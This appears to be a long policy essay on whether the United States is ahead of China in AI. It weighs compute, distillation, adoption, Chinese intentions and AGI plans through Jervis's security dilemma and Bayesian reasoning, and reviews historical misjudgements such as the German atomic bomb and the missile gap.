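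Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required suppliers to get a licence before giving Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in foreign data centres. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). In the example above, where models arrive two months behind, a 12-month interval would mean that the lag reached 14 months before each release and averaged eight months instead of five. Other Chinese labs would fill some of the gap, unless they had lost the same access.

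The rule should also reveal how much computing power Chinese companies were renting abroad. If data centres in Asia lose many customers, Chinese companies had more computing power than national totals suggested. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November, and Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. This is consistent with heavy Chinese use, but a few weeks of prices aren't enough to measure it.

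### How much compute a frontier model needs

Outsiders have also tried to judge a lab's progress from the compute it uses to train each model. Kaplan's December disclosures cast doubt on this method. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have usually been too high, and that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the models it released in 2026. Some of these models advanced the frontier.

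An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so about 32,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. Their combined computing power is less than 2% of what Broadcom shipped in one quarter. A large Chinese company could gather this many chips, or the equivalent, even under export controls. If foreigners believe that a frontier model needs several times more computing power, they will wrongly conclude that China can't train one and will overestimate the American lead.

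In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Kaplan's fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, so compute tracks progress less closely than outsiders expected. Progress could speed up without bigger training runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. If so, a foreign government watching for huge data centres might see nothing unusual while a rival pulled ahead.

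The disclosure is limited to Anthropic, which believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. It also covers only "most" of the company's models, which could exclude the most important ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more compute. Training one model is a small part of what labs do with their chips. They also need compute for experiments and for serving customers, and the American advantage remains in both.

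### From compute to research speed

Parrack uses his compute figures to argue that the United States has room to develop frontier AI more slowly. His argument depends partly on how much faster a lab with more compute does research. More compute lets a lab run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers, but ten times as many researchers don't work ten times as fast, because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times the compute of another does research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI systems are equally capable.

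If research speed rises as a power of compute, the relationship is

speed ratio = (compute ratio)ᵅ

and Parrack's figures imply α = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51. An exponent of 0.5 means that speed grows with the square root of compute, so a lab needs four times the compute to work twice as fast. An exponent of 1 would mean that twice the compute gave twice the speed, and zero would mean that extra compute didn't help at all. Outsiders can't measure the exponent at a frontier lab, so it is worth trying other values:

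| Exponent | Research speed with 3.5 times the compute | Research speed with twice the compute | Compute needed to double the speed | Growth of a 3.5-fold leader's lead per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 10 times | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 1.4 times | 4 times | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 7 months |

The last column assumes that the follower does all its own research and that neither side gets faster over time. At an exponent of 0.5, the follower needs a year to do what the leader does in a little over six months, so the lead grows by almost six months a year.

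But the lag has moved up and down for years without growing by anything like four to seven months annually, so something has been making up for China's shortage of compute. Chinese labs may be more efficient, and they can read published research and learn from American models. The calculation may also fit the future better than the past, because compute can only replace researchers once AI systems do much of the research, which they have started to do only recently. If Parrack is right, the lead should begin to widen as AI systems do more of the research, provided that Chinese labs can't copy the results.

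One of Parrack's conclusions doesn't depend on the exponent. An American lab with 3.5 times its rival's compute could match the rival's research speed using 29% of its own compute, because equal compute gives equal speed. But this conclusion assumes that China's compute stays divided among its companies. If China pooled all of it in one project, that project would have more compute than the leading American lab, unless the leading Chinese lab already holds at least 29% of the national total. Parrack discusses pooling as an objection to his argument. Pooling would be a visible change of policy, though perhaps not immediately.

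### Distillation and stolen models

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps Chinese labs keep up with less compute, because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the research and the lab can reuse each answer many times. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

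Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, although the documents contain no instruction to copy American models. The practice is legal and common elsewhere too, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competing ones.

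In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The US Commerce Department had raised the matter privately in Chengdu in July, and Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. According to an American official, they said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

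The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The American official said that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because if copying explains the narrow gap, American controls on access look more promising and Chinese engineers look less capable.

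Kimi K3 came close to the American models on general tests but fell well short at writing cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. American companies restrict what their models will do in cybersecurity, so a lab training on those models' outputs would get few good examples to learn from. The gap is only weak evidence of distillation, because a Chinese lab that had put less effort into hacking would show the same pattern.

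Blocking distillation would be a better test. If distillation is the main reason for China's progress, the lag should widen when American companies stop it. By November 2026 Zhipu AI (now also called Z.AI) was late with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a person familiar with the matter. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes companies under pressure on both chips and distillation. The remote-access rule also arrived that November, which makes the two causes harder to separate. The most useful evidence would come from a Chinese lab that lost access to American models but kept its chips, or the reverse.

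Theft could close the gap faster than distillation does, because someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model and the lag falls to zero at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by stealing weights, distilling models or copying research secrets, and says that frontier labs are not on track to withstand a state's spies. A government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it off public rankings, so the published lag would still be several months. But the thief would need chips to run the model, and the theft would not reduce the American advantage in compute.

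### Adoption

The claim that China would win on adoption has two parts, which need different evidence. One is that foreigners will use Chinese models because they are cheap and open. The other is that China's own businesses and military will adopt AI faster than America's.

There is good evidence that Chinese models are spreading abroad. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counts more than 100,000 models that developers have derived from Alibaba's Qwen and shared on the platform Hugging Face. That made Qwen the largest model family there in March 2026. Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Price also matters. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios in July that cheaper models, which can cost up to 50 times less, are good enough for many routine tasks.

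When an American company adapts Qwen, the company gets most of the productivity gain. China gets some influence and perhaps useful improvements that other people publish, but little revenue. In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding disputes the idea that the world will divide into users of all-American and all-Chinese AI. He gives the example of Perplexity, an American start-up that offers its subscribers one of Moonshot's Kimi models.

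The evidence on AI use inside China favours Ding. He cites the low rate of cloud adoption among Chinese businesses and his own research on how well each country shares technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military. That research finds China well behind, despite Beijing's long-standing policy of fusing the two. Anthropic's scenario in which China wins with slightly worse models requires China to be ahead. However, cloud adoption is only an indirect measure of AI use. A factory that keeps its records off the cloud could still buy AI-run robots, and a government set on spreading AI might do better than it did with earlier software.

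Compute limits adoption too, because every use of a model occupies a chip. Even in compressed form, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes, so just loading it would fill the memory of 18 H100s. RAND argued in 2025 that China's shortage of compute would hurt it most in deployment, both at home and in selling AI services abroad. Parrack estimates that at equal capability the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China (8.5 units to 0.5). Compute sets only an upper limit on adoption, and the United States could fall far below it if chips sit idle or companies are unwilling to use AI.

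Nobody outside the companies has good figures on use. American developers can count the queries to their own models, but once people download an open-weight model and run it themselves, its developer doesn't know how often they use it. Counts based on paid services therefore miss much of the use of Chinese open-weight models, while download counts include many copies that nobody uses.

| Measure | Estimate in late 2026 | Main source of error |
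|---|---|---|
| General performance | China about 3 months behind (Raschka) or 4 months on average (Epoch AI) | Unreleased American models and tuning to public tests probably make the lag look too short |
| Cyber performance | About 6 to 7 months behind (Epoch AI) | Same as for general performance, with fewer tests to average |
| National compute | United States ahead by about 9 to 1 (Parrack) | Smuggled and rented chips make the American advantage look too large |
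| A leading lab's compute | United States ahead by about 3.5 to 1, for about 1.9 times the research speed (Parrack) | The exponent is uncertain, and copying or pooled Chinese compute could cancel the advantage |
| Use of AI at home | Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate (ChinAI) | Cloud use is an indirect measure and could understate Chinese use of AI |
| Spread of models abroad | More than 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026 (Luong) | Many derived models may have few users, and the users' countries get most of the benefit |

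## Inferring what a rival state intends

Test scores, compute and adoption figures give some idea of what China could do with AI. The race argument also depends on what China would do, which Americans have to infer from what China says and does. This is difficult because a government that fears others does many of the same things as one that wants to dominate them, such as building data centres, training large models, recruiting hackers and hiding its weaknesses.

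### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states have fewer harmless options. Before 1914, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. The British were right that Germany had built its own fleet to use against them, but they often overlooked how the British fleet looked to Germany.

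Two states can get into this situation even if both would happily leave things as they are. Jervis argued that its severity depends on two conditions.

One factor is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defending is easier, extra strength adds more to a state's own safety than it takes from its rival's, so both can be secure. If attacking is easier, the best protection may be to strike first, and even peaceful states behave like aggressors.

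The other condition is whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can buy only defensive weapons and others will recognise it as peaceful, while an aggressor gives warning when it starts buying offensive ones. Together, the two conditions produce four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first | Milder dilemma: states with modest security needs can be safe at the same time |
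| **Offence and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning | Safest: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves |

Jervis thought Europe before the First World War came close to the most dangerous case, because its leaders believed attack had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. They were wrong about the technology. He argued that France and Germany could both have made themselves secure with strong defences, and that a better understanding of the weapons would have put Europe in the safest case. A false belief that attack has the advantage can therefore start an arms race.

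It is often hard to tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thought this went too far, since a fort or a fixed gun cannot occupy anyone's territory. But an aggressor can use defences too. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on anti-aircraft missiles that covered the battlefield.

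### Attack and defence in AI

AI meets the second condition poorly. A model that writes a company's software can also search it for flaws, which a defender would patch and an attacker would use to break in. Up to that point, the attacker and defender have done the same work with the same kinds of chips and staff. An inspector who counted every chip in a Chinese data centre would still not know what instructions its users would give the models next year.

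Jervis described a similar problem with land-based nuclear missiles. A state can use them to retaliate against cities or to strike the other side's missiles first, so having a large number of them is poor evidence of what the state intends. AI is even harder to interpret because, unlike missiles, it has many peaceful uses, so even a government with no military ambitions would want good AI.

The military can also use models that companies built for civilians. In ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology report that the People's Liberation Army is adopting commercial language models. They were arguing for restrictions on China's access to computing power, so they had a reason to stress military use. If they are right, the lack of a separate military programme is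 not very reassuring. But the American military also buys commercial AI, so the practice is poor evidence of aggressive aims.

Some AI work is mainly defensive or mainly offensive. Patching widely used software, guarding model weights and hardening power grids all make a country safer without threatening anyone. Planting hidden access in another country's infrastructure does threaten that country. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) reports that China is continuing such "pre-positioning" for cyberattacks on the United States. Jervis noted that states are especially alarmed by acts that a peaceful rival would have no reason to take, such as building a railway with no commercial value. Planted access resembles that railway, but a government that expected the United States to intervene in a war over Taiwan might also want it as a deterrent. The pre-positioning is fairly good evidence that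 China would use AI for hacking in a war, but weaker evidence that China would start a war.

Whether AI favours attack is disputed, and the answer probably differs by field. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that it could help attackers invent biological weapons. They also cite the dispute over whether it could defeat nuclear deterrence. In cybersecurity, a defender who gets a powerful model first can patch flaws before anyone exploits them, so the advantage may go to whoever gets access first. Biology looks worse for defenders, because an attacker needs only one working pathogen, while a defender may have to vaccinate millions of people.

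The strongest version of the race argument assumes that the first country to build superintelligence could disarm everyone else. That would put AI in the most dangerous of Jervis's four cases, because attack would have an overwhelming advantage and outsiders couldn't tell a project meant for conquest from one meant to prevent it. People who expect AI to change armies slowly, as electricity did, put it in a milder case, where states can safely wait and watch.

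### How much a rival's conduct reveals

A simple calculation shows how little ambiguous conduct can settle. Suppose an American official thinks China is equally likely to be hostile, meaning that it would use an AI lead to coerce or attack others, or fearful, meaning that it wants AI mainly so that nobody can do this to China. A hostile state would build large data centres with a probability of 0.9, and a fearful one with a probability of 0.7. Once China builds them, the chance that it is hostile is

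(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%

The official's suspicion rises by only six points because both kinds of state would probably have built the data centres. It would take nine independent pieces of evidence this weak to raise the suspicion from 50% to 90%. But real evidence is seldom independent. A government that decides to build data centres will also buy chips, add power stations and train engineers, so an analyst who counts each of these separately will become too confident.

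A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would find too expensive to imitate. Peaceful speeches don't qualify, since both kinds of state can make them for nothing. Letting foreign inspectors into the country's largest data centres might. Suppose a hostile state would do this with a probability of 0.1 and a fearful one with a probability of 0.6. The fearful state might still refuse because inspectors could steal secrets or pick out targets. The table shows how officials with different starting suspicions should respond to each act:

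| Initial suspicion that China is hostile | After it builds data centres | After it refuses inspectors | After it admits inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 36% | 4% |
| 50% | 56% | 69% | 14% |
| 80% | 84% | 90% | 40% |

Refusing inspections raises the 50% suspicion by 19 points, about three times as much as the data centres do, while admitting inspectors lowers it by 36 points. But a refusal is informative only if the offer was serious. A government reveals very little by turning down inspections that its rival would not accept for itself.

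The calculation also shows how bad estimates can worsen the security dilemma. Jervis observed that states tend to underestimate how threatening they look to others. An official who thinks that China has little to fear from the United States might put the chance that a fearful China builds large data centres at 0.3 instead of 0.7. The same data centres would then raise the suspicion from 50% to 75%. If Washington sped up as a result, China would have more to fear, and its next round of construction would seem to confirm the suspicion.

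Jervis's example of a costly signal was forgoing anti-submarine weapons. When both sides rely on missile submarines to retaliate, a state that can't hunt its rival's submarines can't disarm it, so forgoing these weapons would show that the state accepted mutual deterrence. But the state might need anti-submarine research to learn whether its own submarines were safe, and it might need the weapons to protect its shipping. Both difficulties apply to AI. A government that stopped all research on AI hacking would not know how others could attack its networks, and it would lose models that are also useful for writing software. Even a peaceful government may therefore find that a strong signal requires giving up too much.

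### Whether China's leaders are pursuing AGI

Much of the debate about China's aims is over whether its leaders are trying to build AGI. This is separate from whether they are hostile, since a government might want AGI for medicine and growth, or might use much weaker AI in a war of conquest. The AGI question matters mainly for the claim that China is already racing towards a decisive advantage.

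The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a September 2025 article for readers who follow Chinese business, calls the AGI race a "misleading narrative" and says that China puts long-term development first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, a 2026 commentary, describes Chinese companies competing to make models cheaper, to spread them widely and to build them into cars, phones and robots. The exceptions are DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive, who do talk about AGI. The commentary advises Americans to give open models more support and asks whether the United States is betting too much on data centres, so describing China as having chosen differently suits its argument.

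Chinese companies would probably behave much as they do now even if they wanted AGI. They are short of chips, so they would have to make their models efficient, and they would need products to pay for the research. American companies that openly pursue AGI sell products too. Brookings itself attributes the Chinese approach partly to export controls and a lack of money. The focus on efficiency and adoption is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese developers would do with more chips.

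Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chips is better evidence. After Washington allowed sales of these chips to China, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two or three years would want every fast chip it could get. If there is a 10% chance that such a government would limit imports, and a 50% chance that one with a longer horizon would, the limits lower the probability that Beijing expects a short race from 50% to 17%. Those probabilities are guesses, and the limits are weak evidence about Beijing's long-run aims, because a government that hoped to dominate AI in 2040 would also want its own chip industry.

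The import limits also suggest that Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency is more than a reaction to American controls, since the drive continued after Washington relaxed those controls. But Chinese officials may have doubted that the relaxation would last.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China published in March 2026, is the government's main guidance to officials, banks and companies until 2030. DigiChina, Stanford University's project on Chinese technology policy, asked specialists to interpret the plan for its *Forum* (2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. One passage calls for exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "general-purpose AI" or AGI. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, prefers the first translation and notes that the government's work report for 2026 doesn't mention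 the idea. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society translates it as AGI.

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, makes the better textual argument in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The plan lists general-purpose large models separately, so the disputed term presumably means something more ambitious. But Qian agrees with Costigan that AGI is not the priority. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI.

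The plan is good evidence that China is not openly mobilising for AGI, because a plan for an open national campaign would probably have included a target, a budget or a lead agency. It is poor evidence against a secret campaign, since the plan might look exactly the same if there were one.

The plan's passages on computing power are ambiguous too. The government wants a national network that pools computing resources, and it will explore building "ultra-large" clusters. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks that pooling is meant to use chips left idle after local governments built data centres without checking demand. Her explanation is sensible, but Beijing might later use the same network to gather compute for one large project.

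### AGI ambitions in Chinese labs

People who think China does want AGI can cite what its developers say. Qian collects statements in which the heads of Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek, and scientists at state-backed institutes, name AGI as a goal or describe a path to it. Many of them expect AGI to require AI that learns by acting in the physical world, often through robots. In this version of self-improvement, a robot tries something, the result becomes training data, and the robot tries again with the improved model. This loop is much slower than the one in the American vision, where AI rewrites its own software.

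Some of these speakers had a financial interest in promoting AGI. Z.ai's chief executive described his path to AGI shortly before the company sold shares to the public. But academics with no shares to sell described similar paths, and one of them, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. Chinese leaders might have invited a leading AI scientist even if they had no interest in AGI, so the briefing shows that Zheng had access to them but not that they agreed with him.

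Work on self-improving AI has also begun in China, mostly under other names. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published research on a system that feeds records of AI agents using tools back into training. It said the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither organisation mentioned recursive self-improvement. Qian doubts they were hiding anything, because automating research saves time and money whatever a lab thinks about AGI.

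For the same reason, this work is better evidence of what Chinese labs can do than of what China's leaders want. It also shows that counting how often officials say "AGI" is a weak way to judge their intentions. Americans who were reassured when the term was missing from Chinese policy may have overlooked the research. Those who were alarmed when the term appeared in 2026 may be reacting to a change in vocabulary.

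Secrecy limits all of this evidence. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. Suppose someone puts the chance of a hidden Chinese AGI programme at 20% and thinks foreigners would have had a 50% chance of noticing it. Seeing no sign of one should lower the estimate to about 11%, which is somewhat reassuring but still too high to dismiss the possibility.

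What Chinese labs publish is further evidence of the government's intentions. Many release technical reports and let anyone download their models. A government that expected to win a decisive advantage soon would probably stop its best labs from giving away their methods. But companies can also keep their work secret for commercial reasons, and Chorzempa notes that the new plan leaves them free to close their models. A sudden halt to publication across companies, universities and state institutes would therefore be much more worrying than one company's decision to charge for its best model.

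### Military AI and the American intelligence assessment

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024 to attract bids from companies. The PLA wanted systems to find ships and submarines, counter American satellites, combine intelligence for commanders and produce deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the projects had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were experiments rather than finished weapons.

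The three researchers work at CSET and wrote for American policymakers. They recommend better defences against Chinese sensors, faster American procurement and talks with Beijing about military AI, and they warn that relaxing chip controls would help the PLA. Outsiders can't easily check their reading of the documents, because these are no longer online and the researchers left out citations to them. The collection contains no classified documents or requests for major weapons, so a secret AGI programme would not appear in it.

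The requests rule out the idea that China cares only about commercial AI, but they are less useful for telling hostility from fear. A military that planned to invade Taiwan would want to find American ships, and so would one that expected an American attack on China's coast. Requests to detect submarines deserve more attention under Jervis's test, since part of America's nuclear deterrent is at sea. But American attack submarines would also threaten Chinese ships in a war, so the PLA has reason to look for them whatever its nuclear plans.

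Researchers at CSET who examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards say China's leaders believe that closer cooperation with civilian companies will allow the PLA to match and eventually surpass American military capabilities. Wanting to surpass a rival goes beyond defence, although a government that feared a stronger enemy might well have the same aim.

In the *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026, a report to Congress required by law, the US intelligence agencies call China the most capable competitor in AI. They say that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030", largely repeating a goal that Beijing announced in 2017, and that it is driving AI adoption at home and abroad. The section on AI doesn't mention AGI or a Chinese programme to build it.

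That silence is weak evidence that the agencies know of no such programme. They could have mentioned one only in the classified version to protect their sources. But they told the public that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, so they do sometimes disclose alarming secret projects.

Political pressure may have affected the assessment too. It credits President Trump by name for results at the Mexican border, and he had recently reached a trade agreement with Beijing. A critique in The National Interest (2026) praises the agencies' attention to China but faults them for hedging on current cyber operations and on the most likely crisis over Taiwan.

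The agencies separated capability from intention in their judgement on Taiwan. They report that the PLA is developing plans and forces to take the island if ordered to. They also judge that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. A reader who saw only the military preparations might have concluded that an invasion was planned for that year.

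### How Washington looks from Beijing

A Chinese official trying to judge American aims has the same difficulty. Washington might restrict chip exports to keep advanced AI out of the PLA, or to keep China poor and weak. Suppose the probability that it would impose the controls is 0.9 if it wants to keep China poor and weak, and 0.8 if it is worried only about the PLA. An official who considered the two motives equally likely beforehand should, after seeing the controls, put the probability of the hostile motive at just 53%.

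Americans have publicly given both kinds of reason. Probasco and colleagues defend the controls by pointing to military use, while Anthropic argues that they could lock in a lead of one to two years over Chinese AI in general. The controls also restrict companies that sell mostly to civilians. American officials can reply that the PLA buys from those companies, but a Chinese official could fairly answer that the same reasoning would justify restricting almost any Chinese technology.

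American statements about dominance give Beijing more evidence of what Washington intends. Chorzempa points out that the AI Action Plan aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The White House wrote the plan for American agencies, companies and voters, and an administration that only feared falling behind might have used similar words to win support. Still, a government that would be satisfied with parity has less reason to call for "unchallenged" dominance.

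Chinese leaders seem to have concluded that American intentions are hostile. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, they have long believed that Washington is coordinating an effort to contain China's rise and undermine Communist Party rule, and they regard the United States and its allies as aggressors. This is a rival's account. The agencies have good access to information, but a suspicious China also makes their warnings more persuasive to Congress. If Beijing were relaxed about American aims, its planning documents should show less concern about foreign pressure.

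In DigiChina's forum, Triolo describes China's new plan as more security-driven than its predecessor, which officials drafted before the main chip controls. It calls for decisive breakthroughs in core technologies and for control over the whole chain from chips to software. Chorzempa quotes its references to "fierce international competition" and its call to "storm heavily fortified positions". These are instructions to Chinese officials and companies, so they are better evidence of official thinking than a speech to foreigners. But a ministry that wanted larger subsidies would also exaggerate the foreign threat, much as American companies do.

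The American agencies partly accept Beijing's account. They say that American leadership in AI "is driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own". When they discuss space, they use Jervis's term, warning that improved American satellites will create a security dilemma for competitors. They do not use the term in the section on AI, though what they describe there fits it.

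Each government can also dismiss the other's concessions. The agencies say that Chinese leaders reduce tension when doing so serves their interests and can "buy time to strengthen" China's position. An official in Beijing could say the same about American chip sales, since David Sacks defended them as a way to keep Chinese AI running on American chips. Some Chinese commentators treated the American calls for a slowdown in 2026 as a trick. It is reasonable to doubt concessions that give up little. But an official who thinks a hostile state would make any concession as readily as a fearful state would can't learn anything about a rival's intentions from even a large concession.

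Beijing has one advantage because American politics is much more open than its own. Chinese analysts can read congressional testimony and company submissions, and follow quarrels between officials. But they also find plenty of frightening statements, and have to decide whether Vance, Bessent or Amodei best represents American policy. American talk of dominance may also affect Chinese aims if it weakens supporters of safety rules in China, as the participant at the Shanghai meeting complained.

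Even careful analysts may misjudge a rival's progress if they look for the kind of AGI their own country expects. Qian argues that each country's idea of AGI reflects what it already has. The United States has chips, so its labs expect a breakthrough in software, while China has factories, so many of its scientists expect one through robots. An American analyst looking for a giant training project could therefore miss an important Chinese advance in robotics, and a Chinese analyst who thought AGI needed a body might underestimate how quickly American software could improve.

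### When intentions change

Even if all this evidence convinced Washington that China had no hostile plans for AI, a supporter of racing could still object that intentions change, especially once a government has a capability that makes new aims possible. Jervis likewise argued that leaders "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path", because people change their minds, new leaders take power and new opportunities appear. A Chinese government that never planned to coerce its neighbours might reconsider if superintelligence made it easy.

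This objection is strong because good evidence about a state's present aims loses much of its value over the time that a lasting technological advantage would matter. For example, the official whose suspicion fell to 14% after China admitted inspectors might assume that a peaceful China has a 5% chance of turning hostile each year and would then stay hostile. On that assumption, the chance that China is hostile after ten years is 49%.

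However, the objection applies equally to the United States. Beijing has to consider future American presidents, and it has already seen US policy on chips and AI safety reverse between administrations. If each government assumes the other will do everything it is capable of doing, neither can reassure the other and both must race regardless of their aims. This is the security dilemma at its worst, and it leads to the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe, including a motive to attack before the other side finishes.

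A rival's future intentions also depend partly on how others treat it. If an American race for dominance raised the example's yearly chance of China turning hostile from 5% to 10%, the chance of a hostile China after ten years would be 70% instead of 49%. Restraint offers no guarantee, because a reassured China could still change its mind, but that possibility is a reason to care about what makes such a change more likely.

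The objection is strongest if an advantage in AI would be sudden and permanent, because nobody could respond after the rival's aims changed. If the advantage would build up over years, other governments could watch for warning signs and react. Jervis argued that states which can survive being cheated don't have to respond to the first ambiguous threat. He thought the best kind of security was passive, protecting a state without giving it the means to menace others. For AI, that would include better-guarded labs, hardened networks and defences against biological attack. These would protect Americans whether China was hostile all along or became hostile later, and they would give Beijing little new reason to be afraid.

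## Past misjudgements of rivals' weapons programmes

Archives, defectors and satellite photographs have shown how well governments judged some earlier rivals. Officials feared some weapons that barely existed and overlooked other, real ones.

### The German atomic bomb

From 1939 to 1944, many Allied scientists believed that Germany might be ahead in building an atomic bomb. They had good reason to, since Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938 and the physicist Werner Heisenberg had stayed in Germany. Germany also controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and, from 1940, a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need.

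The German army decided in early 1942 that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. German physicists kept working on a reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

An Allied intelligence mission called Alsos followed the advancing armies to investigate Germany's atomic bomb programme. In late 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The mission found the last German reactor in a cave at Haigerloch in April 1945.

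The United States spent about $2 billion on its own bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945. Fear of Germany had been a reasonable motive for starting the project, but the United States continued it after learning that Germany was far behind.

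### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first two satellites, Sputnik 1 and 2. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Americans called the expected Soviet superiority the "missile gap".

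Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history declassified in 2011, compares the later forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have. The CIA, the military services and other agencies produced the joint forecasts, from which the Air Force regularly dissented. The figures for September 1961 come from that month's estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department later published.

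| Date of estimate | Launchers in mid-1961 (joint) | Launchers in mid-1963 (joint) | Launchers in mid-1963 (Air Force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | little changed | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 | about 250 |
| **Actual number** | **4** | **91** | **91** |

The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The agencies detected nearly every successful Soviet missile test and could estimate the missile's range and payload, but they knew almost nothing about production or deployment. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat was too serious to leave them out. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile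 Gap'* (1970) includes his note and a 1968 review of the affair by the agency's Howard Stoertz.

The analysts filled the gaps with assumptions. The Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, so they assumed it would deploy the missile widely. They based the low end of the February 1960 forecast on the output of one factory and the high end on two. In a June 1959 paper, CIA analysts accepted Nikita Khrushchev's boast that mass production had begun.

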